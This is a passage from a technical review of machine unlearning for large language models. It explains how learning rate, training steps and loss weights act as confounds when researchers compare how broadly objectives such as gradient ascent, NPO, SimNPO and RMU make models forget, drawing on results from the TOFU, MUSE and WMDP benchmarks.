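# Unlearning strength and hyperparameter tuning as confounds in comparing how far unlearning objectives generalize

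## Unlearning objectives and tests of how far forgetting spreads

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. With large language models, the reasons are mostly privacy, copyright and safety. A person may want their records removed, a publisher may object to a model reproducing its novels, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the data would work, but it is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore train the finished model a little further, using a loss function that makes it less likely to output the unwanted material.

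Researchers who introduce a new unlearning loss function often report that it makes models forget more broadly than older ones do, so that the model fails on reworded questions as well as on the exact text used for unlearning. The loss function may be the reason, but the researchers may also have applied it more strongly or tuned its hyperparameters more carefully than those of the older ones.

### Removal and retention

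An unlearning run trains a model to forget the examples in a forget set, while using the examples in a retain set to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, call these two goals removal and retention. Removal succeeds when knowledge tied to the forget set deteriorates markedly, and retention succeeds when performance on everything else is maintained. Utility loss is any drop in performance on knowledge and abilities that the model should keep.

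Removing the target facts conflicts with retaining the rest, because an update that disturbs one fact also disturbs weights that other facts depend on. Either goal is easy to meet alone, the first by damaging the model until it produces nonsense and the second by leaving it unchanged.

### The main objectives

An objective is the loss function that an unlearning method minimizes. It does not include the settings of a particular run, such as the learning rate (which scales each update) or the number of steps. A model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ after the prompt $x$, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in the original model. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The average of this loss is $L_f(\theta)$ over the forget set and $L_r(\theta)$ over the retain set.

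Gradient ascent minimizes

$$-L_f(\theta),$$

which amounts to ordinary training in reverse: the answers in the forget set become less and less probable. This loss has no floor, so the run keeps pushing even on answers that the model has already lost. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named the usual outcome catastrophic collapse. Utility drops quickly to zero and the model starts to write gibberish.

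Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$-L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between retention and removal. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the retain and forget terms equal weight, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) attaches $\lambda$ to the forget term in its own method, so a larger value means more forgetting. Comparing values of $\lambda$ across papers therefore requires checking which term it multiplies.

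A variant replaces the retain term with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$-L_f(\theta) + \lambda K_r(\theta).$$

Here $K_r(\theta)$ is the average divergence between the original and current models' next-token predictions on the retain set. This term keeps the model close to its original predictions, whether or not they were correct, whereas gradient difference trains it toward the correct answers.

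Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for collapse, has the forget term

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f \log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. In plain words, it lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the original model and eases off as the answer becomes improbable. The easing-off is visible in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

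$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta} + p_0^{\,\beta}}.$$

At the first step, the two probabilities are equal and $w$ is 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the run has halved the probability of every token in a twenty-token answer. The whole answer is then about a million times less probable, and $w$ has fallen to roughly 0.4. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays closer to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

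Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected to the comparison with the original model. During the first pass through the forget set $w$ stays close to 1 for most examples, whether they are easy or hard to forget, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$. In the same form as NPO, its forget term reads

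$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f \log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right).$$

It lowers the per-token probability of each answer, less strongly for long answers than for short ones. The margin $\gamma$ is zero by default, and a larger margin makes the forgetting stricter.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on hidden activations, the vectors that one layer of the network passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, in one version of the paper under the name CUT. With $h_\theta$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $h_0$ for those of the original model, $u$ for a fixed random vector and $c$ for a scaling constant, it minimizes

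$$\mathbb{E}_f \lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_r \lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the activations on forget-set text toward a single meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations on retain-set text where they were. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the activations for both parents reach the same point, the later layers receive identical input, so the model has to answer questions about either parent the same way.

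Two papers that report results for "NPO" may have minimized different functions. Researchers usually run NPO with a retain term, but Fan and colleagues add the ordinary prediction loss, while Wang and colleagues add the KL term. The KL term also varies, since Maini and colleagues measure the divergence from the original model to the new one and Wang and colleagues reverse the direction. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) also point out in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for such experiments, that the NPO code for one common benchmark differs from the code for another.

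### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most of the evidence on these objectives comes from three benchmarks. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (the forget set). Because the facts exist nowhere else, they can also train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. The "forget quality" score comes from a statistical test of how closely the unlearned model resembles this comparison model. "Model utility" combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general world facts.

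*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It sets six criteria for unlearning: no verbatim recall, no recall of the content, no trace that the text was in the training data, preserved utility, stable behaviour under large deletion requests, and stable behaviour under repeated ones.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but Dorna and colleagues report 3,668. The aim is to lower accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing, while preserving the model's score on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

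### Wanted breadth and collateral damage

Breadth of forgetting is how far forgetting reaches beyond the exact text of the forget set. Some of this reach is intended. Someone who asks a company to delete their home address wants the address itself removed, not just one sentence that contains it. Maini and colleagues warned early on that an algorithm might change the model's output only around a particular query, which they called "a false promise of unlearning". Later work supports this concern. Dorna and colleagues cite a study by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simply paraphrasing the input could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

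The most direct test uses a held-out phrasing, a wording of a forget-set fact that was not used in unlearning. TOFU supplies such wordings for its answers. One original answer states that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The paraphrase uses "primary literary genre" instead, and a false version gives the genre as Romance. Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of the paraphrased true one. A model that still holds the fact gives a low ratio even if it no longer recites the original sentence. However, the questions in the original benchmark are the ones the model saw in training. Dorna and colleagues thought this inflated scores and switched to paraphrased questions.

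Forgetting is harder to test when the format changes between unlearning and evaluation. In MUSE, the forget set is running text. Shi and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage and measure how closely its continuation overlaps with the real one, and separately ask it questions about the content. WMDP goes further. In the WMDP experiment of *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, the forget set consists of papers and documents on the hazardous subjects and the retain set is Wikitext, a general text collection, while the test is multiple choice, unlike anything in the unlearning run.

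Whether forgetting should spread to related facts depends on the request. For WMDP, Li and colleagues deliberately collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge they want removed, reasoning that a model without the groundwork will also lack much of what builds on it. Some spread across a subject is therefore welcome. bioS, a test by Shkabrii and colleagues, instead requires the model to keep related facts. They train a model on 1,024 fictitious people, each with an occupation and a university major, and then unlearn only the occupations. The model should no longer be able to identify Isabelle Naomi Ashton as a manager, but it should still answer that she majored in physics.

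Loss of the physics degree would be collateral damage, meaning the forgetting of facts that should be kept. Collateral damage tends to affect closely related facts first. When Maini and colleagues ran gradient difference on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, performance on the remaining fictitious authors fell sharply along with performance on the forget set. Performance on real authors fell less, and performance on general world facts barely changed.

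A score for breadth therefore means little without a score for damage. Maini and colleagues print an answer that a model gave after two passes of the KL variant, and the answer breaks down into repetitions of the word "running". A model in that state fails the original question, every paraphrase and every change of format, so it would look excellent if judged on breadth alone.

### Extraction strength

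Several of the comparisons in this field rely on extraction strength, a memorization score that asks how little of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Let $k$ be the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model, always choosing its most probable next token, reproduces everything that remains. Then

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

Lower means more forgotten. (The published formula indexes the tokens slightly differently, which can shift the count by one.)

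In the invented answer "Her father was a florist and her mother taught chemistry", each of the ten words counts as one token. Before unlearning, the model produces the sentence from the question alone, so $k$ is 0 and the score is 1. After a mild unlearning run, it gets the father's job wrong but finishes the sentence correctly when given the first five words, up to "florist", so $k$ is 5 and the score is 0.5. After a stronger run, it needs the first nine words and supplies only "chemistry", so $k$ is 9 and the score is 0.1. If it gets even that last word wrong, $k$ is 10 and the score is 0.

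Wang and colleagues chose this score after testing five candidates against four kinds of disturbance, including jailbreak prompts and brief retraining on the forgotten material. A sound score should rank models in much the same order before and after a disturbance, and extraction strength was the most reliable by this standard. Dorna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by building 60 models, half with the target facts and half without, and testing how well twelve scores could tell them apart. Extraction strength scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio scored slightly higher, at 0.95, but it held up less well when they retrained the models or stored their weights at lower precision, and extraction strength came first overall.

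The score requires an exact match, so on the original wording it misses facts that the model can still express in other words. Wang and colleagues therefore compute it on both the original answers and paraphrased ones. Before any unlearning, their Llama-2-7B model scored 0.77 on the original wording of TOFU's 5% forget set and only 0.41 on the paraphrases. A low paraphrase score after unlearning is thus partly due to the low starting score, and it is fairer to measure how far the score fell.

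### Unlearning strength as a confound

A confound is a factor that differs between the things being compared and also affects the outcome, so a difference in outcome may be due to that factor instead. Suppose a team unlearns the same facts with objectives A and B, using a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for A and $1\times10^{-5}$ for B, and then tests both models on reworded questions. The model unlearned with A still answers 15% correctly, and the one unlearned with B answers 40%. The team can't yet conclude that objective A causes broader forgetting, because A's learning rate was five times as high. At that rate, B might also have come down to 15%, or to 10%.

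The learning rate is one part of unlearning strength, which is how hard a run pushes its objective through learning rate, steps and loss weights. Strength has to be judged by its effects on the model, because the same learning rate can move a model much further under one loss function than under another. Maini and colleagues ran all four of their baseline methods for five passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the settings were equal but the strengths may not have been. In the invented case, accuracy on the retain set would help show whether the strengths differed. If A had also cut that accuracy from 90% to 60%, while B had cut it only to 86%, we would suspect that A had changed the model more overall.

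Tuning can confound a comparison in the same way. If the team had tried thirty settings for A and kept the best, but copied B's settings from an older paper, part of A's lead would come from the search. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that results in this field depend strongly on such choices, and that the criterion used to pick one model from many runs can change which method ranks first.

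## How learning rate, training steps and loss weights set the strength of unlearning

Every unlearning run repeats one operation. The optimizer turns the gradient of the objective into a direction and moves the weights a small way along it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,d_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d_t$ is the direction at step $t$. The learning rate sets the length of each update, the number of training steps sets how many updates there are, and the loss weights help determine the direction $d_t$. NPO's constant $\beta$ and RMU's constant $c$ also affect the strength of unlearning, although papers tend to present them as part of the method.

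### Learning rate times steps

If the directions $d_t$ all have about the same length, the distance a run of $T$ steps can move the weights grows with the product $\eta T$. Fifty steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ and twenty-five steps at $10^{-5}$ both give $2.5\times10^{-4}$, so as a first guess the two runs are equally strong.

The product is only an upper limit, since successive steps partly cancel when they point in different directions. The stated learning rate can also be higher than the average rate over the run. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) raise the rate over the first tenth of a run and then gradually lower it to a tenth of its peak, so the average rate is about 55% of the reported rate.

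Papers often report the number of passes over the forget set instead of the number of training steps, which can hide differences in step count. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to erase everything a model knew about individual fictitious authors. In one experiment they enlarged the forget set but kept to six passes and a batch size of two, so ten questions take 30 steps and forty take 120. Utility fell as the forget set grew for four of the five objectives, and Ma and colleagues think the extra steps are the likely cause. In TOFU, likewise, forgetting 10% of the authors takes ten times as many steps as forgetting 1% if the passes and batch size stay the same.

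Xu and colleagues also measured how far unlearning shifted the model's internal activations, averaged over its layers. They put a 6-billion-parameter model through 100 successive unlearning requests with gradient ascent. The shift on forget-set text was 9.6 at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, 11.5 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 133 at $3\times10^{-5}$. The first two shifts are too close to tell apart, given the variation between random seeds. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, 9.1% and almost zero, respectively. Accuracy that low can't fall much further as unlearning gets stronger, yet the models were in very different states. Brief retraining on the forgotten text brought accuracy back to about 80% at the two lower rates, but only to 2% at the highest.

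### The overall scale of the loss

Under plain gradient descent, $d_t$ is the gradient itself, so multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. Most unlearning runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, which behave differently. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it moves the weight by

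$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the gradient for one weight holds steady at 0.002. Then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 0.002, and the weight moves by $\eta$. If we multiply the whole loss by 100, both become 0.2, and the weight again moves by $\eta$.

The cancellation isn't perfect. It fails for gradients as small as $\varepsilon$, but Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, and a gradient of total length 1 spread evenly over 6 billion weights is about $10^{-5}$ per weight. They also clip gradients, shrinking any gradient longer than 1 before passing it to Adam. A larger loss makes clipping more frequent, which changes how much each batch counts. Both effects are small compared with that of a hundredfold change in the learning rate.

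Under Adam, a factor in the loss largely cancels, but only if it multiplies every term. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) puts separate weights on a retain term, a forget term and a third term that pushes apart the activations for forget-set and retain-set text. Doubling all three weights would barely change a run, so the three weights amount to two ratios. Tang and Khanna fix two of the weights at 1 and tune the one on the forget term. When an objective has only a forget loss and no retain term, the weight on that loss is almost no guide to the strength of unlearning.

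### The retain weight

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, write gradient difference with a single share $s$ for the retain set:

$$s\,L_r(\theta) - (1-s)\,L_f(\theta).$$

Apart from overall scale, this is the usual form with $\lambda = s/(1-s)$, so shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to $\lambda$ of 1/9, 1 and 9. They tried all three on TOFU's 10% forget set with Phi-1.5, a small open model. Verbatim memorization of the forget set fell from 1 before unlearning to 0, 0.027 and 0.805, respectively, and utility fell from 1 to 0, 0.308 and 0.992. The same objective thus ruined the model at a share of 0.1, badly damaged it at 0.5, and made it forget little at 0.9.

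The share of 0.9 that was too gentle for Phi-1.5 was strong for Falcon-1B, a model of similar size, where memorization fell to 0.041 with utility at 0.434. In Mistral-7B, memorization stayed at 1. Other factors may explain part of this spread, because Bu and colleagues chose learning rates from a list of three and trained only small added matrices in the 7-billion-parameter models. Even so, a value of $\lambda$ copied from a paper on one model may be far too high or too low for another.

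Adam also changes the effect of raising $\lambda$. It keeps the step at roughly the same length, so raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 9 gives the retain term a larger share of each step and the forget term a smaller one.

Values of $\lambda$ also can't be compared directly across objectives. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lists $\lambda = 1200$ for RMU and $\lambda = 1$ for NPO on the same WMDP task. RMU's losses are squared distances between activations and NPO's come from log-probabilities, so the two weights have different units. RMU's retain term also has zero gradient at the first step, when the activations still equal the original ones, so even a weight of 1200 has no effect until the model has changed. The same is true of a KL retain term, but the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set can affect the model's parameters from the first step.

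Even a fixed $\lambda$ gives a shifting balance. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked the forget and retain gradients during NPO runs on MUSE's news articles, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The two gradients mostly pointed in partly opposite directions, and the combined update kept switching between favouring one loss and favouring the other. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the two gradients and $\phi$ for the angle between them, a small plain gradient step lowers the forget loss only if

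$$\lVert g_f\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert g_r\rVert\cos\phi > 0.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\cos\phi$ is $-0.5$. Once the retain gradient is more than twice as long as the forget gradient, the step makes the forgotten answers more probable again. NPO can easily reach that state because its forget gradient shrinks during training.

### NPO's temperature

To see how fast it shrinks, let $r$ be the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its original probability. The original probability is a constant, so the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$. For NPO's loss on that answer, the chain rule then gives

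$$\nabla\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta.$$

Gradient ascent minimizes $\log p_\theta$ on the same answer, so the fraction in front of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ is the weight $w$ introduced earlier. Since $r$ and therefore $w$ start at 1 for every $\beta$, NPO trains the model almost exactly as gradient ascent does in a very short or very gentle run, and comparing the two after such a run reveals little about how they differ.

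The two also coincide as $\beta$ approaches zero. In that limit $r^\beta$ is close to $1+\beta\log r$, so the loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is constant, and $\log r$ differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by another constant. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for both the loss and its gradient.

If each token in a twenty-token answer has dropped to 61% of its original probability, $\log r$ is about $-10$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $r^\beta$ is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and $w$ is 0.54. With $\beta = 0.5$, $r^\beta$ is $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, and $w$ is 0.013. The gradient on this answer is therefore still about half as large as in gradient ascent when $\beta = 0.1$, but close to zero when $\beta = 0.5$.

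| $\log r$ | $w$ at $\beta=0.05$ | $w$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $w$ at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| −50 | 0.15 | 0.013 | below $10^{-10}$ |

Only the product $\beta\log r$ matters, so halving $\beta$ doubles how far $\log r$ must fall before the push to forget weakens by a given amount. The value of $\beta$ therefore sets a soft limit on how much the model forgets.

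It also changes how much an extra step lowers the log-probability of an answer. If gradient ascent lowers it by 1 at every step, the total fall is 10 after 10 steps, 100 after 100 and 1,000 after 1,000. If NPO with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies each of those moves by $w$, the falls are roughly 4.5, 9 and 14. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified setting, where gradient ascent can drive a model away from its starting point at a rate linear in the number of steps and NPO does so exponentially more slowly.

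Adam weakens the contrast somewhat. If $w$ falls at the same pace for every answer, this rescales the whole loss, and Adam cancels the change once its running averages catch up. In the settings of Xu and colleagues, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 20 steps. With Adam's common default, it covers about 1,000 steps, which is longer than many unlearning runs, so the updates do shrink. Adam doesn't cancel differences in $w$ between answers or the drop in the forget term's weight relative to a retain term.

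### RMU's target scale

The gradient of RMU's forget term with respect to the activations $h$ is $2(h - c\,u)$, which grows with the distance to the target point $c\,u$ and is zero at the target. A larger $c$ therefore moves the target further away and makes the forget term heavier relative to the retain term. For an activation of length 5 at right angles to the unit vector $u$, the target is 8.2 away when $c = 6.5$, the value that Reisizadeh and colleagues list for RMU. When $c = 65$, the target is 65 away and the initial forget gradient is about eight times as large. Restoring the original balance would require raising $\lambda$ as well.

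The same paper shows that a learning rate can mislead when it is given without the loss weights. BLUR is a procedure that removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. Applied to RMU's losses, it uses a learning rate of 0.04, which is 800 times the $5\times10^{-5}$ used for ordinary RMU. But BLUR also multiplies the forget gradient by 0.00125. Under the plain update rule that Reisizadeh and colleagues write down, the forget gradient is therefore scaled by $0.04 \times 0.00125 = 5\times10^{-5}$ in each step, exactly as in RMU. The retain gradient is scaled by 0.04 in BLUR and 0.06 in RMU. Under Adam, the small weight would not shorten the step in this way, and the 800-fold difference would remain.

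### Varying strength within one objective

Researchers can isolate the effect of unlearning strength by keeping the objective fixed and changing one setting at a time. Bu and colleagues did this for equally weighted gradient difference on TOFU and found that both forgetting and retention varied widely with the learning rate. They also replaced their hand-tuned rates with a rule that adjusts the rate during the run. For gradient difference with a retain share of 0.9 on Phi-1.5, this lowered memorization from 0.81 to 0.20 and utility from 0.99 to 0.42, with the same loss function and weights. Their own method, which scales the forget and retain gradients to equal length before combining them, was no less sensitive. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ it failed to forget, and at $10^{-4}$ the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on the retain set fell from 100% to around 50%.

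Ma and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model every five unlearning steps, up to 25, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Under gradient ascent, scores on the target author and on everything else dropped with more steps. Adding the KL retain term gave much the same pattern. Gradient difference better preserved scores on world facts, real authors and the retain set. All five objectives did more damage to knowledge of the other fictitious authors, which the model had learned about in fine-tuning, than to knowledge from its original training. A utility score built from general facts can therefore miss much of the damage that extra steps do to knowledge close to the target.

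Reisizadeh and colleagues varied the forget weight, the learning rate and $\beta$ together for BLUR with NPO's forget loss on MUSE's news articles. A large $\beta$ preserved the retain set but did not remove the forget set, as expected from the formula for $w$. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was too low to remove the forget set while preserving the retain set, but $2.5\times10^{-5}$ with $\beta = 0.05$ did both. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, the best values were a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.4$, eight times the best $\beta$ for the news articles.

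The most detailed sweep is in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (June 2026). Zhou, Jiang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned mathematical reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. They tried to remove its ability to solve 150 competition problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. To measure damage to its other abilities, they used 200 competition problems from other areas and 256 grade-school problems. Before unlearning, the model solved 45 of the 150 target problems, 77 of the 200 other competition problems and 188 of the 256 grade-school problems.

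Zhou and colleagues ran 50 steps of gradient ascent both on all the weights and with their method, MAST, which updated only 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices and froze everything else. Each cell shows how many problems the model still solved from the forget set, other competition problems and grade-school problems, in that order.

| Learning rate | All weights | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 42 / 80 / 184 | 41 / 79 / 188 |
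| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 22 / 56 / 172 | 37 / 76 / 190 |
| $7\times10^{-6}$ | 0 / 7 / 13 | 37 / 78 / 185 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 71 / 182 |
| $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 58 |

With MAST, the number of problems in the forget set that the model still solves falls from 41 to 37 to 28 as the learning rate rises from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-5}$, the model has also lost six problems from each of the two other sets. The drop from 41 to 37 is weak evidence that a higher rate increases forgetting, because three runs at $5\times10^{-6}$ with different random seeds left 37, 37 and 41 problems solved. The result of 28 is well below that range.

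When gradient ascent updates all the weights, the usable range of learning rates is much narrower. Raising the rate by 40%, from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $7\times10^{-6}$, cuts the number of grade-school problems the model solves from 172 to 13. Even the lower rate removes too much, because the model then solves only 22 of the forget problems, compared with 34 before its extra training in reasoning.

### Equal settings and unequal effects

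Zhou and colleagues then ran gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO for 50 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and described the three as tested "at matched strength". The description fits their results with all weights updated: the models still solved 22, 23 and 20 forget problems, and the damage elsewhere was also similar. But using the same settings does not guarantee equal strength. In their table, MAST and the full update share an objective, a number of steps and the $5\times10^{-6}$ learning rate, yet the weights moved 0.211 under MAST and 0.747 under the full update, and the models solved 37 and 22 forget problems.

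Equal settings can produce different unlearning strengths in more ways when the objectives differ. The forget gradients may shrink at different rates, or weaken relative to the retain term at different points in the run. Successive steps may reinforce one another under one loss and partly cancel under another. The shared learning rate may also be close to the rate at which the model collapses under one objective but far from that rate under another.

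Xu and colleagues show how large the gap can get. They tested several objectives on arXiv abstracts and GitHub code under four combinations of learning rate and number of unlearning requests. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the forget set, then on the retain set. The original model scored 78.9 and 65.5.

| Learning rate, requests | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | NPO with KL term |
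|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 6 | 36.3 / 36.1 | 77.0 / 64.0 | 71.6 / 59.4 | 67.6 / 56.1 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$, 100 | 16.8 / 14.4 | 78.8 / 65.5 | 78.3 / 64.1 | 78.8 / 65.5 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$, 100 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 51.0 / 52.3 | 77.6 / 64.3 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 2.3 | 37.8 / 37.9 | 64.3 / 55.9 |

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and 100 requests, gradient ascent has destroyed the model, plain NPO has damaged it, and NPO with the KL term has hardly changed it. Gradient ascent would forget most broadly of the three on a test with reworded questions, but that result would not be useful evidence about its loss function. Gradient difference is harmless at $3\times10^{-6}$ but ruins the model at $5\times10^{-6}$, so its rank would depend on which of these two nearly equal rates the researchers picked.

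The rows are ordered by learning rate times number of requests, which should track $\eta T$ if the requests are of similar size. For gradient ascent, forget accuracy falls steadily as this product grows. For NPO, the pattern fails in the first two rows, where six requests at the high rate lowered forget accuracy more than a hundred requests at the low rate did, despite the smaller product. So even within one objective, two runs with the same product need not be equally strong.

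More training can also widen the gap between methods. Tang and Khanna trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU with NPO and SimNPO, and gave each run a score that combined forgetting and utility. SimNPO led by 0.688 to 0.648 after ten passes and by 0.734 to 0.654 after fifteen. Its lead doubled because the extra passes helped SimNPO but barely changed NPO's score. For other pairs of methods, changing the shared learning rate can reverse their ranking.

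## Whether stronger unlearning forgets more beyond the forget set

Applying an unlearning objective more strongly usually makes a model fail on more reworded questions, but in the published runs, similar facts that the model should keep often disappear almost as quickly. Forgetting spreads less reliably to other formats. For example, a model can fail most questions about a group of people and still complete their biographies correctly.

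### Shared weights or overfitting

The argument for a link between strength and breadth starts from shared weights. Suppose a run trains the model to forget the answer $y$ to the question $x$, and $x'$ asks for the same fact in other words. One plain gradient-ascent step on $x$ changes the log-probability of $y$ after $x'$ by roughly

$$-\eta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

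The dot product is large and positive when both wordings depend on the same weights in the same way. Unlearning one wording then makes the model forget the other too, and a higher learning rate or more steps strengthens this effect. The measurements by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this, since forgetting became hard to reverse only at the learning rate that shifted the activations most.

Suppose a model loses a fact in a given wording once the log-probability of the answer has fallen by 10. Each unlearning step lowers it by 1 in the trained wording, by 0.4 in a new wording, and by 0.2 for a similar fact about an author the model should remember. The model then loses the trained wording after 10 steps, the new wording after 25, and the fact it should remember after 50. The same objective therefore looks narrow after 20 steps and broad but selective after 30, and by 60 steps the model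 has lost all three.

The rival prediction is that stronger unlearning overfits the exact training text. The overlap between wordings may not stay at 0.4 throughout a run, because the model may come to react to the opening words of each training question. Further steps would then strengthen that reaction without affecting the model's knowledge of the underlying fact. NPO could also stall because its gradient shrinks once an answer has become improbable in the trained wording, even if the model still gives that answer in other wordings.

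Both accounts allow a gap between trained and new wordings at moderate strength, so finding one does little to distinguish them. As the run continues, the model will also fail on the new wordings if the forgetting happens in shared weights, but its accuracy on them will level off if the run is overfitting.

### Reworded questions

*CE-U* (Yang, 2025) reports the most complete set of numbers for a single objective. The CE-U objective has no retain term and, at each token of a forget-set answer, trains the model toward its own current predictions, but with zero probability on the correct token. Yang unlearned TOFU's 5% forget set from Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ and tested the model with reworded questions after each pass. The scores below are ROUGE recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order.

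| Passes | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forgetting on reworded questions grows with every pass, as the shared-weights argument implies. But the model's score on the fictitious authors it should keep is never more than 0.09 above its score on those it should forget. The run mostly removes what the model learned about fictitious authors in general and leaves its knowledge of the wider world intact.

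The pattern depends on how many authors the model has to forget. When it had to forget 1% of them, five passes at the same learning rate left a score of 0.34 on those authors and 0.59 on the others, which is fairly selective. When it had to forget 10%, which takes ten times as many steps per pass, the scores were 0.45 on those authors and 0.46 on the others after one pass, and 0.15 and 0.13 after two.

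Yang also repeated the runs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, and the results show that equally broad forgetting can cause different amounts of damage. On the 5% forget set, the smaller model Phi scored 0.59 on the authors to forget and 0.62 on the others after three passes at the high rate, and 0.56 and 0.77 after nine passes at the low rate. The low-rate run forgot slightly more on reworded questions and did much less damage, even though the product of its learning rate and number of passes was less than a sixth as large. This advantage nearly disappeared on the 10% forget set, where the closest pair of runs scored 0.60 and 0.66 at the high rate and 0.62 and 0.70 at the low rate.

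*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varied the learning rate for several other methods and found the same general trend. After 60 training passes without reworded questions, higher rates generally lowered accuracy on the forget set and destroyed utility, including accuracy on reworded questions about retained facts.

### Training examples and held-out examples

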